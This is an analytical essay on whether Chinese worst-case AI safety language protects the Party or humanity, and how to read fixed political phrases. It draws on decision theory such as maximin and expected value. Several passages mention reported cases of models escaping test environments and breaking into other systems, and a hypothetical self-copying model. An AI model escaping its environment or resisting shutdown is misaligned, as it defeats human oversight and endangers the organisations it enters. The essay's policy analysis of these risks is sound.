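More recent law also protects people in ways that have little to do with the Party's survival. Zou Xuegeng (2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, describes an opinion the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September. Under it, a company or individual that creates and uses a recognizable digital double of someone without consent infringes that person's rights. A provider is liable if its AI generates content that damages someone's reputation or privacy and it fails to act in time after a complaint. Zou also cites Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, which calls for better monitoring and assessment of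 AI risks. The regime-security reading explains why political content comes first in the 2023 rules, but it does not explain everything China regulates.

### The case for humanity

The opposing case starts from principles that China asks every government to follow. Its 2023 initiative called for "common" security, and in Shanghai Xi rejected putting one country's security above that of others. The Xinhua commentary of 19 July 2026 adds that AI's steady progress should mean steadiness for the whole world (天下之稳) as well as for one country. If Chinese leaders apply this principle to themselves, it goes far beyond a promise to control Chinese chatbots and forbids them to risk global disaster to make their country, or their own rule, more secure.

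They probably do not apply it to themselves, since they use it mainly to criticize American policy. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that defining AI risk has become a form of international competition. In Dong's account, Americans stress "existential risks" from "frontier models", which makes American companies essential partners in controlling them. China calls AI safety "a global public good", which challenges Western dominance and supports a larger role for other countries. Dong does not conclude that the dangers are imaginary, and a government can sincerely hold a view that benefits it. But because China benefits from its position, its diplomatic texts are weak evidence of what its leadership fears.

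Texts for readers in China are a better test. Chen's article lists "the well-being of all humanity" among the values that should guide AI, according to an English translation of its opening, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026). The next sentences discuss education, health care and a better life, so humanity appears there as a beneficiary of AI, not a possible victim.

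Three other texts published in China after Xi's July speech come closer to the subject. The first is the Xinhua commentary, which the Chinese military's news site reposted within half an hour. The second, *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* ("Understanding the 'thousand-*li* horse' metaphor for AI"; Gu Yekai, 2026), appeared in *People's Daily* on 7 September and explains Xi's image of AI as a fast horse. The third, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up the construction of a safe and controllable system for AI development"; Zhang Hongshi, 2026), appeared in the same newspaper on 1 December. Zhang is the head and Party secretary of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences.

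| Text | Harms, in the order they come | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua commentary, 19 July | Algorithmic bias, narrow information feeds, data misuse | Comes later, as a danger to human welfare |
| Gu, 7 September | Bias, fabrication, misuse | Comes last, as a horse without reins |
| Chen, 13 September | Political security, cyberattack, espionage, foreign monopolies, social governance, warfare | Not among the six |
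| Zhang, 1 December | Hallucination (false output), data misuse, deepfakes, loss of control, malicious misuse | Fourth of five |

The order of each list is not a reliable guide to which risks the writer considers most serious. Zhang seems to move from everyday faults to rarer and more serious ones, so a late position could even indicate a more serious risk. Chen's list begins with the field that the doctrine puts first. It is more useful to compare the harm each writer expects. Zhang connects loss of control and malicious misuse with damage to "public safety" and ethics. Only the Xinhua reporters connect loss of control with the welfare of humanity, and they do so in one sentence.

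Zhang and Gu are both mostly concerned with the Chinese public. Neither describes a threat to humanity's survival, and neither mentions political security, which counts against the view that the Party's writers always mean threats to Party rule. This focus on the public also fits Sheehan's reading of the 2024 plenum decision, which put AI safety alongside epidemics and industrial disasters.

Gu's essay also repeats Xi's language on control without accepting the idea behind it. Gu writes that AI is moving from "passive training" to "autonomous evolution", and warns that a horse without reins may escape human control. But he also writes that AI has no consciousness, and that whether it creates value or risk depends on who uses it, how and for what purpose. If so, a careful user has nothing to fear from the system itself. Many AI researchers would disagree, because a system can pursue a harmful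 goal even if it isn't conscious and its user doesn't want the harm.

Some Party writing from shortly before the speech was openly dismissive. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article for the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*, Yang Jianlei (2026) described panic about "machines replacing humans" as a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgment. Yang sees AI as a tool of production meant to free people from dull and dangerous work. His phrase may refer to jobs as much as to survival, but his advice is to stop treating AI as an independent actor.

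In texts for Chinese readers, the language of human control mostly comes from Xi's Shanghai speech, which was addressed to foreigners. Zhang, Gu and the Xinhua reporters all quote it, as does a *People's Daily* essay of 4 November, which uses Xi's question about how people should live with thinking machines to introduce an argument about cybersecurity. None of the four texts is an order to officials, though Zhang proposes steps officials could take, such as closer monitoring of high-risk systems, records that auditors can check and a human fallback.

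The best domestic evidence for the humanity-wide reading is a news article in the Party-run newspaper *Guangming Daily*, *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* ("When AI starts to cross the line, how can the international community tighten its safety fences?") (Cao, 2026). It describes American companies whose models had broken out of test environments and entered other organizations' systems. Cao cites a view that such intrusions are no longer improbable "black swans", and adds that if AI systems keep improving themselves, people may lose the chance to correct mistakes afterwards. This is close to what AI researchers mean by catastrophic loss of control, but Cao bases it on events rather than on Xi's wording. A Party newspaper also has other reasons to print a story about American failures.

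### Would a runaway AI threaten the Party too?

It may not matter much whose survival the leadership has in mind. An uncontrolled AI could disable the army's communications, manipulate officials or take over the systems through which the Party governs. A party that tolerates no rival centre of power has an especially strong reason to prevent this. On this argument, even leaders who cared only about their own position would try to keep AI under control, and everyone else would benefit.

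The argument holds in the extreme case, because no political order, in China or elsewhere, would survive an AI that took power permanently. Some of the same tools also serve both aims. Officials who register algorithms to police content learn which companies run the most popular models, and officials who can order a chatbot offline for a political error can also do so after a safety failure.

But two people can fear the same outcome and still disagree about how much risk of it to accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying an AI system early raises the chance of a runaway AI by one percentage point but cuts the chance that the Party loses power through unrest or foreign pressure by two. A leadership that cared only about staying in power should deploy the system, because either event would end its rule and the total risk has fallen. It would accept any trade that lowered that total,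 however many people the AI might kill. For humanity the trade is terrible, because a runaway AI is far worse than a change of government in one country.

Real leaders care about more than holding power. They have families, and most would rather lose office than die. They may also care about the country or humanity for its own sake. These motives narrow the gap between protecting the Party and protecting humanity but don't close it, and the fear of falling behind the United States widens it again.

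Convergence also depends on the leadership recognizing the danger in time. The Party sees rumours, leaks and foreign restrictions every day, but the danger of a runaway AI may become obvious only when it is too late to act. Every threat Chen describes under his heading on political security comes from hostile people using AI. He could have made the convergence argument there, which would have put loss of control at the top of the state's agenda.

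### Where the aims part

The conflict is clearest with an AI system that obeys the state perfectly. Such a system might read private messages, identify potential protesters and direct the police, or it might select military targets faster than any officer can check them. It would be "under human control" in every sense Xi has used. It could make Party rule more secure, but it would leave ordinary people less protected from abuse, because it would not refuse an order as some police officers or soldiers might. The military system would also endanger people in other countries, since an error in a crisis could start a war before anyone had reviewed it.

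Chen's sixth risk shows how strong the incentive to build such systems is. He writes that whoever uses algorithms to perceive more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. This is a warning about China's rivals, but also a reason for China to build the same systems. If the leadership gave up a useful military or surveillance system because it was too dangerous to the rest of the world, that would be strong evidence that its worst-case language covers humanity as a whole.

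The aims conflict in a different way over the open release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its restrictions. Xi encourages open source, and Caixin (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported on 13 September that he had proposed an initiative on open and inclusive AI to the BRICS group of emerging economies. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad and weaken the closed American "ecosystems" that Chen complains about in his fourth risk. But they also complicate political security, because users can strip out the censorship that the 2023 rules require. Chen's complaint about "Lobster" appeared on the same day as Caixin's report.

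It is harder to judge whether open release is good for humanity overall. A release cannot be undone if it proves to be a mistake, but open models can help people defend themselves. In one of the incidents Cao describes, the platform under attack ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and used it to stop the intrusion. China supports open release even though the Party loses some control over content, which shows that China does not always put political control first. But concern for humanity may not be the reason for the policy, because the economic and diplomatic gains would be enough to explain it.

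The most direct test of the leadership would be whether it disclosed an AI accident. If a model at a Chinese laboratory copied itself to outside computers and engineers needed a day to stop it, laboratories elsewhere that used similar methods would need to know quickly. But the leadership would have reasons to keep quiet, because an admission could alarm the public, reveal what Chinese AI can do and give Washington an argument for tighter restrictions. Officials in Wuhan suppressed early warnings about COVID-19 when the facts were embarrassing and still uncertain, as the facts of an AI accident would probably be.

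Zhang supports sharing risk information between countries, but only on the premise of "safeguarding national security and development interests". Officials could use that condition to withhold news of almost any serious accident. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), goes further than Zhang on transparency. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, starts from bottom-line thinking and asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". He wants algorithms, data flows and interactions between people and machines to be transparent, so that investigators can establish who was responsible for an accident. That would help a government learn from a disaster but would not oblige it to tell anyone else. The Soviet authorities announced the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation.

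Secrecy is also dangerous for the Party. Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University, whom Cao interviewed, points out that a country whose systems are invaded by an AI cannot easily tell a technical accident from deliberate sabotage. It may treat the intrusion as an attack even if the company responsible calls it a failed test. A leadership that wanted to avoid this misunderstanding would have a selfish reason to warn the affected government, at least in private. If the accident never crossed the border, the leadership would have no such reason to warn other countries, even though the next laboratory to make the same mistake might not be able to stop it.

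## Bottom-line thinking compared with formal reasoning about rare disasters

Leaders who want to prevent a disaster, whether for the Party's sake or humanity's, must decide how much to give up for protection they will probably never need. Economists and philosophers have developed several rules for such decisions. Bottom-line thinking resembles each of these rules in some way, but lacks the parts needed to reach a definite answer.

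### Expected value and maximin

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. By this measure, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 10. A planner who chooses by expected value will accept a risk of disaster if the disaster is unlikely enough and the probable gain is large enough.

A planner using maximin finds the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule does not use probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the idea in the 1940s, and the philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

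Suppose a company's project will earn 10 if all goes well but has a 1% chance of an accident that loses 1,000. The company can spend 5 in advance on a safeguard that eliminates that loss.

| | No accident | Accident | Expected value, 1% chance | Expected value, 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 10 | −1,000 | −0.1 | 8.99 |
| With the safeguard | 5 | −5 | 4.9 | 4.99 |

At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected value without the safeguard is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −0.1. With the safeguard it is 4.9, so a company that goes by expected value buys it. A company that follows maximin also buys it, because the worst case is then a loss of 5 instead of 1,000.

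If the chance of an accident is only 0.1%, the first company does better on average without the safeguard. The second still buys it, and would even if the chance were one in a billion. The companies choose differently only when the chance is below 0.5%, the point at which the safeguard costs as much as the average loss it prevents. The first company therefore needs to know only whether the chance is above 0.5%, not its exact value.

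### When nobody knows the probability

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put probabilities on the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, applies this distinction to AI in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). He doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years. He also warns against assuming that the future will be like the past, a shortcut that John Maynard Keynes described. Earlier inventions may have done no horrific harm, but that is little evidence about AI.

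Rawls recommended maximin only for unusual situations in which the chooser has little or no idea of the probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and risks outcomes under the other options that one can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable disaster would justify any expense.

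Loss of control over AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and arguably the one about unknown probabilities. The condition about gains is harder to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and Chinese leaders plainly care about such gains.

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was a bad rule in general. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the better job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so a follower of maximin has to stay in New York. This objection is much weaker when the probability of disaster is unknown, but Sunstein raises another that remains strong in that case. A society that faces many possible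 catastrophes of unknown probability could spend so much on eliminating one that it had nothing left to deal with very bad things that were 90% likely.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting before the evidence is complete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage, but the rule leaves open how much to spend. The more demanding Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautions even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends a version for catastrophes, under which it makes sense to take precautions against worst-case scenarios.

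Expected value is hard to apply to fat-tailed risks, in which the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000, a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000, a 0.01% chance of losing 100,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 10 to the expected loss, so the total depends on how far the list goes. With a thin tail, the probabilities fall so quickly that the largest losses add little to the total.

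The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ignorance can fatten the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. Scientists who are unsure how the climate system works have to assign some probability to those outcomes, and further observations do not remove it. In some such cases the expected value does not exist. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, stressed that this result requires strong aversion to risk as well as fat tails. Nobody has measured the tail for AI, but Weitzman's reasoning suggests that even if AI is most likely to turn out well, a few unlikely cases can account for most of the expected harm.

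### Two worst cases

Now suppose that installing the safeguard causes a delay that could let a rival get ahead and leave the company 1,000 worse off in total. Both options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. If the company broke the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, it would skip the safeguard regardless of which disaster is more likely, because gaining 10 is better than losing 5.

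The company can still use expected value to decide if it can estimate both dangers. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the safeguard is worth buying as long as the chance that delay ruins the company is below about 0.5%. The precautionary principle is less useful. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) asks whether it offers any useful guidance, since a precaution against one danger often creates another.

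Xi's instruction does not settle such cases either. Xi warned in October 2015 that if a major risk struck and China could not withstand it, the country might have to break off its progress towards a "moderately prosperous society", the Party's development goal for 2020. He was judging risks by their severity, as he did later when he used harm to national rejuvenation as the standard. But by the later standard, an uncontrollable AI and falling permanently behind the United States could each be the worst case.

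Official statements mostly avoid ranking development and safety. Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative gives the two equal weight. Premier Li Qiang said at the 2025 World AI Conference that AI development must be weighed against the security risks, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). Li thus acknowledged a trade-off, but he did not say how much weight each side should get.

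The Politburo came closer to ranking safety and development in August 2025. A theoretical article in People's Daily (2025) quotes the Politburo's instruction to hold firmly to the "bottom line" that safety must not be sacrificed for development. An official who saw slower AI progress only as lost growth would have to put safety first. But an official who agreed with the 2025 white paper that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity could count falling behind as a safety failure too, and the ranking would then not help them choose.

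Chinese commentators disagree about how much security and development conflict. Jie Dalei, a scholar of international relations at Peking University, describes three kinds of relationship between the two, only one of which is mutual reinforcement. Zhang Xin wrote an opinion article for Huanqiu on how China can hold the initiative in AI governance. He lists loss of control among AI's dangers and accuses some Western countries of trying to use AI to contain others. Zhang wants China to seize the opportunity boldly while keeping to the bottom line.

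Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues in the China Daily interview *Superintelligence development* (2026) that safety should be the top priority. The headline is "Better slow than sorry". A Chinese scientist can therefore rank the two dangers in the official press, but Xi has not done so in his published remarks.

The missing ranking matters more for AI than for most hazards on Xi's list. Zhejiang's evacuation before the typhoon did not make another catastrophe more likely, but months of testing an AI system might let a rival pull ahead.

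The tie also depends on the two losses being equal. A country that falls behind may catch up later, as China has done in several industries, but people who lost control of AI could never regain it. If the company would lose 100,000 in an accident and only 1,000 to its rival, maximin again favours the safeguard. Ranking loss of control as the worse danger seems better, at least for anyone who cares about humanity as a whole.

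A leader in Beijing could reply that Chinese caution does not prevent the larger loss, because an American company might build the uncontrollable system anyway. Trump did little to weaken that argument when he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews reported. An agreement that slowed both countries would weaken the argument, since neither would fall behind by testing more.

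### Where bottom-line thinking fits

Bottom-line thinking does not use probabilities. The Xi'an glossary mentions calculating risks but gives no method for it, and neither do Xi's main explanations of the doctrine. An official who follows them therefore cannot tell which dangers justify a given precaution. Maximin also does without probabilities, but it provides a definite rule for choosing.

The doctrine also differs from maximin because it still aims for the best result. If the company in the example can cancel its project and end up with 0, maximin requires it to cancel, since 0 is better than the loss of 5 it might suffer with the safeguard. An official who followed Xi's formula would buy the safeguard and go ahead. At a 1% risk, maximizing expected value leads to the same decision.

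A closer match may be a rule that Sunstein takes from experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people how a society should distribute its goods. Most rejected both Rawls's focus on the worst-off and simply maximizing the average. They preferred the highest average that left nobody below a minimum. Bottom-line thinking has the same form, with a limit to hold and a best result to pursue above it. But such a rule works only if some option is certain to stay above the limit. If every option might breach it, as with the two worst cases in AI, the planner has to decide how large a chance of a breach is acceptable, which again requires probabilities.

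Under bottom-line thinking, as under the precautionary principle, officials should act early. In the October 2015 speech, Xi quoted an old maxim about planning for trouble before it sprouts and thinking about it before it exists. Anyone who took this literally would not wait for proof that an AI system could escape before acting. The doctrine's focus on dangers to the whole system also partly resembles Weitzman's reasoning. But Xi does not say how quickly such dangers become less likely as they get worse, and that rate determines how far they should dominate a decision.

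The doctrine includes a premise that none of the formal rules has, that preparation preserves the initiative. The economists Chen Jian and Guo Guanqing (2023), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, call the strategic initiative the core of coordinating development and security, and trace it to the socialist system and the Party's leadership. In the example, this means the safeguard's net cost is less than 5, because buying it also puts the company in a better position to compete.

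That is often true. A province with emergency stocks can reopen its factories sooner after a flood, and customers may prefer an AI system they can trust. But officials who assume it is always true have no reason to ask what they should give up for safety. The assumption also fails for permanent loss of control, which by definition leaves people without the initiative.

### Five tests of worst-case language

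These comparisons suggest five signs that worst-case language guides decisions: a named scenario, weight given to severity, a sacrifice made in advance, a trigger for action, and revision when facts change. Because so much Chinese planning is secret, the presence of a sign is stronger evidence than its absence.

A planner needs a named scenario because every rule discussed here requires some description of what could happen. "AI risks" is too vague, but an engineer can assess whether a particular safeguard would help if "a model copies itself to outside computers and its developers cannot shut it down." The planner does not need to know how the model would escape or how likely that is, though the threat should be realistic, as Gardiner requires.

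Worst-case reasoning gives more weight to severity than ordinary priority-setting, in which officials deal first with whatever happens most often. A November 2025 risk ranking by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, shows the difference. According to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, the academy ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which it considered likely but not very severe. It gave medium-low priority to loss of control, despite "very high severity", because it thought this unlikely in the near term, but it still advised long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

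That order could be right under expected value if loss of control were unlikely enough, but the newsletter reports no probabilities to check this against. The order fits maximin poorly, because maximin would put loss of control first and the ranking places this extremely severe danger below a fairly mild one.

Paying for a precaution in advance is good evidence that leaders fear a catastrophe, because they have strong reasons to avoid the expense. Sunstein observes that politicians may unjustifiably delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. The precaution must also require the government to give up something it would rather keep, so holding back a profitable model until it passes a safety test is much stronger evidence than building a chip factory that planners wanted anyway.

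The case for a trigger comes from dangers that regulators do not yet understand. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) advises regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood to buy an "option", which means paying now for the ability to prevent the harm later. For example, a government might pay for the equipment and staff to shut down a large data centre quickly. The option is worth little if nobody has decided in advance which observation would trigger its use, because officials under pressure can nearly always find a reason to delay.

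AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the law to include a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies. Zhou wants strict criteria for using this power, to prevent abuse. Published criteria would also make it harder for officials to ignore a warning.

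Decisions need revision because the facts they depend on change. In the example, a company that goes by expected value should drop the safeguard if it learns that the risk is 0.1% rather than 1%. Even a follower of maximin should reconsider if the worst outcome turns out to be milder than expected. Sunstein notes that as people learn more, they can sometimes put probabilities on dangers that they could previously only list. Officials should therefore relax measures that have become unnecessary as well as tighten those that are too weak.

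Revision is also harder to fake than a named scenario or heavy spending. Officials who are only responding to pressure from above can name a danger and spend heavily on it, but they have little reason to change course when the evidence changes. The academy's ranking of loss of control as medium-low priority will be a useful case, because it rested on the judgment that loss of control was unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. *Guangming Daily* has since described American models breaking out of their test environments. If the academy keeps that ranking, it should be able to explain why those incidents did not change its estimate.

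## Fixed political phrases and how to read them

Party texts contain many *tifa*, authorized wordings that officials repeat exactly. "Bottom-line thinking" is one of them. Readers who see it in speech after speech may suspect that it is empty. Whether they are right depends on how the Party creates such phrases and what officials do with them.

### Who authorizes a wording

The Swedish historian Michael Schoenhals described formalized language as "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state" in his classic *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), which Robert Barnett quotes in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*. Bureaucrats do much of this managing by issuing frequent circulars on correct terminology. Schoenhals thought these circulars shaped public discourse more than ideology did. On this account, leaders approve a phrase because they find it politically useful,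 whether or not they believe it.

Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, describes what happens before a phrase becomes public. For a major document, leaders appoint and guide a drafting team, which revises its drafts in response to comments, and the Politburo usually approves the result. In 1986, a group of officials working on political reform agreed on the content of their plan, then debated for two days what to call it. They chose "building a socialist democracy", which went into the report to the next Party Congress.

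Exact repetition matters partly because the Party claims its wordings are scientific, so a different wording would express a different finding. In 1953 the Central Committee told ministries and newspapers to stop writing "technology leans to one side" and instead write that China should "learn from the advanced science and technology of the Soviet Union". Repetition also makes disagreement easier to spot, because an official who uses a different phrase cannot easily claim the change is only stylistic.

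Because these phrases are so stable, changing one word can signal a decision. Until 2013 the Party said markets played a "fundamental role" in allocating resources. That year it changed the phrase to "decisive role", and official outlets explained the difference to readers. The Central National Security Commission's addition of extreme-scenario thinking to bottom-line thinking in May 2023 was probably significant too. But this reasoning applies only to fixed phrases, not to looser wording such as Xi's shifts between preparing for "the bad" and for "the worst".

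### Instruction, loyalty and priority

Some phrases are instructions, such as the "1.8-billion-*mu* red line" for farmland. The land ministry announced in 2008 that this minimum was binding, and the government followed with regulations. Officials can tell whether they have complied by measuring the farmland.

Officials also repeat phrases to show loyalty, a practice called *biaotai* (表态), "declaring one's position". According to The China Story's *The Language of Discipline*, local leaders in 2016 began citing a new slogan, the "Four Types of Consciousness", which included consciousness of "the core" and of the need to keep in line. The Central Committee did not confirm the slogan and Xi's status as the core until October. Local leaders who used the slogan before then were showing loyalty to Xi, not announcing a new policy. Such displays can crowd out real work. One local official told the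 sociologist Xueguang Zhou, whom Wang quotes, that a report to superiors is not good if it leaves out the projects they designated, however much else the office has done.

A phrase can also signal a priority. In 2002 Jiang Zemin, then the Party's leader, declared development its top priority. From 2014 Xi tried out several wordings that put security on the same level as development. Wang searched Chinese newspapers for the wording that eventually prevailed, an "integrated approach to development and security", and found one reference in 2014, none in the next two years, and about 50 a year from 2017 to 2019. There were 655 in 2020, when the Central Committee adopted the phrase for the next Five-Year Plan, and 1,594 in 2021.

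Wang interprets the quiet years as resistance from other leaders. That may be right, but a Chinese explainer, translated in the Center for Strategic Translation's *What is the Deeper Significance of the Phrase “Leverage the New Security*, finds the same pairing in the 2017 Party Congress report. If the leadership had already accepted the wording in its most authoritative document, resistance is a weaker explanation for the years after 2017. Leaders may not yet have decided to build an economic plan around it.

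Xi used "bottom-line thinking" for all three purposes at the January 2019 seminar. He told officials to assess risks, signaled that risk had become a higher priority, and gave everyone below him a phrase to repeat.

### Clear orders and vague ones

Many scholars have believed that Beijing governs by vague slogans and leaves local officials to work out the details. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University, tested this on 4,923 directives that the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Party's Central Office issued between 1978 and 2017. After reading more than 190 of them closely, Ang chose 184 keywords that mark a directive as vague, approving or forbidding, then scored every directive by its keywords, adjusting for length. A clustering algorithm set the cut-off points between categories.

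| Type | What the directive does | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Leaves open what officials may do, or invites them to experiment | 23% | 1979 guidelines telling localities to develop rural enterprises "according to local conditions" |
| Black | States clearly what officials can or should do | 20% | 1984 guidelines telling officials to help these enterprises |
| Red | States clearly what officials must not do | 14% | 2011 decision capping annual water use at 670 billion cubic metres |
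| Neutral | Handles routine business | 43% | Notices of meetings and new committees |

Apart from routine business, clear directives outnumbered vague ones by about three to two. New industries, including e-commerce and AI, had the highest share of grey directives, at 59%. Red directives were most common in public security (28%), banking and securities (27%) and land (24%). Ang attributes this pattern to leaders allowing flexibility where they are uncertain and drawing firm lines around political stability, national security and shared resources.

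In Xi's first five years, 71% of the directives on new industries were grey and none were red. The data end before the crackdown on big technology companies and the 2023 rules on generative AI, whose bans on content are red in Ang's sense. They show how leaders worded their orders, not whether officials obeyed.

Ang classified whole documents, so classifying a single phrase takes some judgment. "Adhere to bottom-line thinking" looks grey, because it neither forbids nor approves any specific action and each office has to work out its own worst case. But grey directives often give officials room to experiment, whereas Xi tells them that preventing major risks is a political duty. Researchers who later extended Ang's scheme added a "yellow" category for orders that impose a task under high pressure, and the phrase is partly yellow too. An official given a vague but urgent order is free to choose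 the means but may be afraid of choosing wrongly. A numerical bottom line, such as the farmland minimum, is clearly red.

### Whether wording predicts policy

The most ambitious attempt to predict Chinese policy from official text is the Policy Change Index. In *Reading China*, Chan and Zhong (2018) built it from 1.9 million *People's Daily* articles published between 1946 and March 2019. They treat front-page placement as a sign of high priority. For each quarter, they train a neural network on articles from the previous five years to predict which ones appeared on the front page. They then test it on other articles from those five years and on articles from the quarter itself.

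Chan and Zhong score the network with a measure called F1, which combines two shares: how many of its front-page guesses are right, and how many of the real front-page articles it finds. Simple accuracy would mislead, because only 11.8% of the articles were on the front page and a model that always guessed "inside page" would be right 88% of the time. The index is the gap between the two scores:

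PCI = |F1 (previous five years) − F1 (new quarter)|

With invented scores of 0.65 for the earlier articles and 0.45 for the new ones, the index would be 0.20. A large gap suggests the editors have changed their view of what is important.

The Policy Change Index jumped months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the start of market reforms in 1978, their acceleration in 1993 and their slowdown in 2004. Zhong (2024), in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China’s Next Moves*, adds that in 2019 the index gave no reason to expect substantial Chinese concessions in trade talks with the United States. The talks broke down two weeks later.

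That is a good record, but it covers few events, and Chan and Zhong compared the historical ones with the index long after they had happened. They also acknowledge that their model represents words using software trained on *People's Daily* articles up to 2017, so its "prediction" of 1958 used some information from after that year.

More important for worst-case planning, the index cannot predict decisions that leaders do not advertise. Chan and Zhong's examples include the start of the Cultural Revolution and the four-trillion-yuan stimulus of 2008. Leaders could easily keep a plan for an AI emergency quiet too, so a flat index would be weak evidence that no such plan existed. The index also tracks where editors place articles, not which fixed phrases the articles contain. It supports the view that propaganda often changes before policy does, but it does not show that a particular phrase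 will lead to action.

Researchers who count phrases study the wording more directly. China Media Project's *Watchwords the Life of the Party* (2012) tracks terms in Party Congress reports and in *People's Daily* back to 1949. One peak in the use of "intra-party democracy" came in 1956, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev attacked Stalin's personality cult. The newspaper was reacting to the attack, so the count could not have predicted the attack.

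Word counts can also mix different meanings. CSIS's *China's 20th Party Congress Report* treats the rise in mentions of *anquan* (安全, "security" or "safety"), from 54 in the 2017 congress report to 91 in 2022, as significant. But some of these mentions concern workplace safety or supply chains, as China Media Project's *Buzzword Babble* (2022) points out. Counting only the full phrase "national security" still gives a rise of 60%, close to the 69% for all mentions of *anquan*, so the mixed meanings make little difference here.

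Neither count shows whether policy changed. Pei (2022), in *Policy Continuity with Rhetorical Escalation*, finds that the 2022 report described the outside world in much darker terms but mostly summarized existing policy. On that reading, the new language came after the decisions. According to SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, scripted propaganda also rose from 7% of newspapers' front-page content in 2012 to 20% in 2021, and newspapers increasingly reprinted the scripts word for word. A phrase can therefore spread faster than it used to even if leaders care no more about it.

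For AI, comparing whole directives may be more useful than counting words. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) applies a trained classifier to pairs of Chinese AI directives from 1980 to 2024 to judge whether the second broadens, narrows or reverses the first. Under Xi, it finds 1,147 expansions, 86 restrictions and 18 reversals. Changes of direction appear in 9.7% of national pairs but only 1.6% of provincial ones, so a reader looking for a new policy will learn more from one central document than from many provincial ones. The classifier makes mistakes (it was right in eight of ten spot-checks on later documents), but expansions outnumber restrictions by 13 to one, so Xi's warnings about AI have not led to a general tightening.

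Wang thinks careful reading of *tifa* can reveal what leaders have decided, but is modest about forecasting. Wang admits to past errors and cites an October 2022 Bloomberg story headlined "Xi May Drop 'Development First' Slogan at China's Party Congress". Days later, Xi's report to the Congress kept the slogan in slightly revised form.

### Why a formula need not be empty

Readers have reason to suspect that a formula is empty, because officials do recite phrases without acting on them. Party leaders complain about this. Xi has said that learning cannot stop at memorizing concepts and *tifa*, and a senior *People's Daily* editor has urged officials to oppose "false loyalty".

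The Party uses fixed phrases for almost everything, including its most consequential decisions, so a phrase's being a formula is little evidence of whether the policy behind it is serious or empty. Widespread repetition shows that leaders have authorized the phrase. To judge whether the policy is serious, a reader has to look at what the authorities do next, such as whether they issue binding rules, spend money or hold someone responsible for results.

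The Party Congress adopted the phrase "socialist market economy" in October 1992. It is as formulaic as any in the Party's vocabulary, and at the time it could have passed for an attempt to please both sides of an argument. But over the following years Zhu Rongji, who became premier in 1998, brought tax revenue back under central control and restructured the banks. Ang's data show that firm orders accompanied the loose slogan. Under Jiang and Zhu, 37% of directives on banking and securities were red, as were 56% of those on land.

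By contrast, the phrase "political reform" outlasted the policy by many years, so anyone who judged the policy by how regularly leaders repeated the phrase would have noticed its end late. Zhao Ziyang, then the Party's leader, gave political reform its own section in the 1987 Congress report, when reformers wanted to separate the Party from the government. The idea lost most of its force after the crackdown on the democracy movement in 1989, but the phrase appeared in every Congress report up to 2017. By then Xi was moving the Party further into the government's work. The share of central directives that the State Council issued alone had fallen to 72%, from at least 83% under earlier leaders, while the share it issued jointly with the Party's Central Office had reached its highest level since 1978. China Media Project found that the phrase was missing from the 2022 report, for the first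 time in almost 40 years.

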